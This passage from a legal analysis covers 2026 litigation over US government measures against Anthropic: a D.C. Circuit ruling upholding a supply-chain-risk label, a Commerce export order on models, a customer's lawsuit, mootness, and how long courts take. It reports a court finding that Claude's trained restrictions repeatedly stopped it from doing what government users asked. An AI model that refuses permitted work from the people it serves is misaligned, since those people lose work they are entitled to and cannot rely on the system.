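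On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

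In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority (Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, and Judge Rao) found that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

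Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under that reading, a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. The majority dismissed the point about deployed models because the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would also train. It considered any failure to give advance notice harmless because Anthropic later received the evidence and failed to change Hegseth's mind. On speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

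Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it requires deliberate deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority is right that "any person" is broader than "adversary", and it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But Henderson has the better reading of "manipulate". Developers train nearly every frontier model to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition would make almost all of these models supply-chain risks.

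The two courts conflict on free speech because they explained the same dispute in opposite ways. They differed partly because Judge Lin was also reviewing the social media posts, with their insults and the boycott, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under section 4713.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The exclusion was still in force in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge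 blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

### What keeps a case out of court

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review whether most agency decisions are arbitrary or exceed the statute, so Lin could review the designation on those grounds. Congress exempted decisions under ECRA, the export control law, from this review. A company that receives an export order can still bring constitutional claims or argue that the agency acted entirely outside its powers, but in 2025 the Supreme Court said the latter argument rarely succeeds and compared it to a "Hail Mary pass".

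This exemption protects the weakest part of the June order, the theory that using a model remotely counts as exporting it. A judge applying ordinary review would decide whether Commerce had read the law correctly, but under the stricter test Commerce might win even with a wrong reading, as long as it was not outrageous. A challenger could argue that the exemption covers only powers that ECRA grants, and that Commerce cannot avoid review by calling something an export.

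Secrecy is another obstacle. Just Security notes that the government does not publish "is informed" letters, and at first outsiders could not be sure which law the June letter cited. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, four days after Anthropic received it. Without that leak, a customer challenging the order would have had to guess its legal basis.

**The Legion lawsuit.** On 23 June, Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government. *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (MLex, 2026) reports that the company claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. Relying partly on the Berman Amendment, Legion argued that the order went beyond what either ECRA or IEEPA allows. It asked the court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

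Legion first needed standing, which means showing that the order harmed it and that a court could fix the harm. It said the order was disrupting its product and operations every day, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. The government could reply that its letter covered only foreign nationals, and that Anthropic had chosen to cut off Americans too. Legion has the better argument, because a complete shutdown was a predictable result of the letter, and in 2019 the Supreme Court accepted standing based on other people's predictable reactions to a government decision. Anthropic could easily have shown standing, but it negotiated instead of suing.

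Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, a week after Legion sued. No ruling on Legion's claims has been reported. The withdrawal gave the government a strong argument that the case was moot, meaning that a court had nothing left to stop.

Courts often accept the argument that a challenge is moot after an emergency. In *Eden, LLC v. Jim Justice*, a federal appeals court dismissed a challenge to West Virginia's COVID-19 restrictions because the governor had lifted them and there was no reasonable chance they would return. The D.C. Circuit (2025) did the same after the Defense Department dropped a policy on certifying the service of noncitizen soldiers. The D.C. Circuit (2007) never decided whether ordinary review applies to arms export decisions because that dispute had also become moot.

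But the government cannot end a case just by temporarily stopping the conduct being challenged. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the no-fly list years after the FBI had taken him off it, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on. Legion could make a similar argument, since Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the June order. The government would answer that nobody knows whether he will reimpose it.

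### How long courts take

In case A, officials might need to keep a model offline for only a few days or weeks, while its developer fixes the jailbreak or possible victims repair their systems. The table compares that period with how long courts have taken, counted from the date of each measure.

| Measure | First important ruling | Later ruling | What happened in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
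| Steel mill seizure, 1952 | A judge blocked it after 3 weeks | Supreme Court, after 8 weeks | The government kept formal control for most of that time |
| Ralls wind farms, 2012 | A judge dismissed most claims after 5 months | D.C. Circuit, after 21 months | Ralls was under orders to sell |
| First TikTok ban, 2020 | A judge blocked it after 7 weeks | None on appeal | The download ban never took effect |
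| IEEPA tariffs, 2025 | A trade court ruled against them after nearly 4 months | Supreme Court, after about a year | The government collected more than $100 billion |
| Anthropic, section 3252 | A judge blocked it after 3 weeks | Final ruling, after nearly 6 months | More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns |
| Anthropic, section 4713 | The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it after 5 weeks | The same court upheld it after nearly 7 months | The 180 days for removing Claude from Pentagon systems ran out |
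| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order, 2026 | None reported | None reported | Commerce lifted it after 18 days |

Even the fastest of these rulings took longer than the June order lasted. An unlawful withdrawal order could therefore achieve its purpose, and cause most of its damage, before a judge blocked it. Courts matter more for lasting measures, such as tariffs or a permanent exclusion from government contracts.

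To get a temporary restraining order sooner, the company would have to show that it is likely to win, that without the order it would suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the order would serve the public interest. The public interest would be difficult to show during an attack on hospitals in case C. In case A, it would depend on how serious the jailbreak was, and a judge would have only a few hours to choose between two technical accounts of the jailbreak.

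### Negotiation and injunctions

Lawyers who advise companies often assume that such disputes end in a deal, as the June dispute did. Rozenshtein observed at the time that both sides wanted to settle it quickly, and that the government wanted to because a long ban on a frontier model could weaken confidence in the American AI industry. Ralls also settled with the government in 2015, after the company had won in court.

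But judges have often granted injunctions, including against the steel seizure, the first TikTok ban and the Pentagon's designation under section 3252. An injunction can also lead to a deal. In March 2021 a judge blocked the Pentagon from treating the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a military company, and two months later the Pentagon agreed to drop the label.

Anthropic's choices in 2026 suggest when it makes sense to sue and when to negotiate. In March it faced a lasting exclusion, senior officials had publicly insulted it, and it could challenge one of the designations through ordinary court review. It sued within a week. In June it faced an order issued under a law that allows very limited court review. It could end the order by fixing a filter, and it negotiated. A developer in case A would probably negotiate too, unless it thought the demand was a pretext. It might have reason to suspect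 this if officials left similar models alone, as they reportedly planned to do in June.

A deal ends the shutdown sooner than a lawsuit would, but then no court decides whether the order was lawful. Commerce could send the same kind of letter to another developer, which would have no ruling to rely on.
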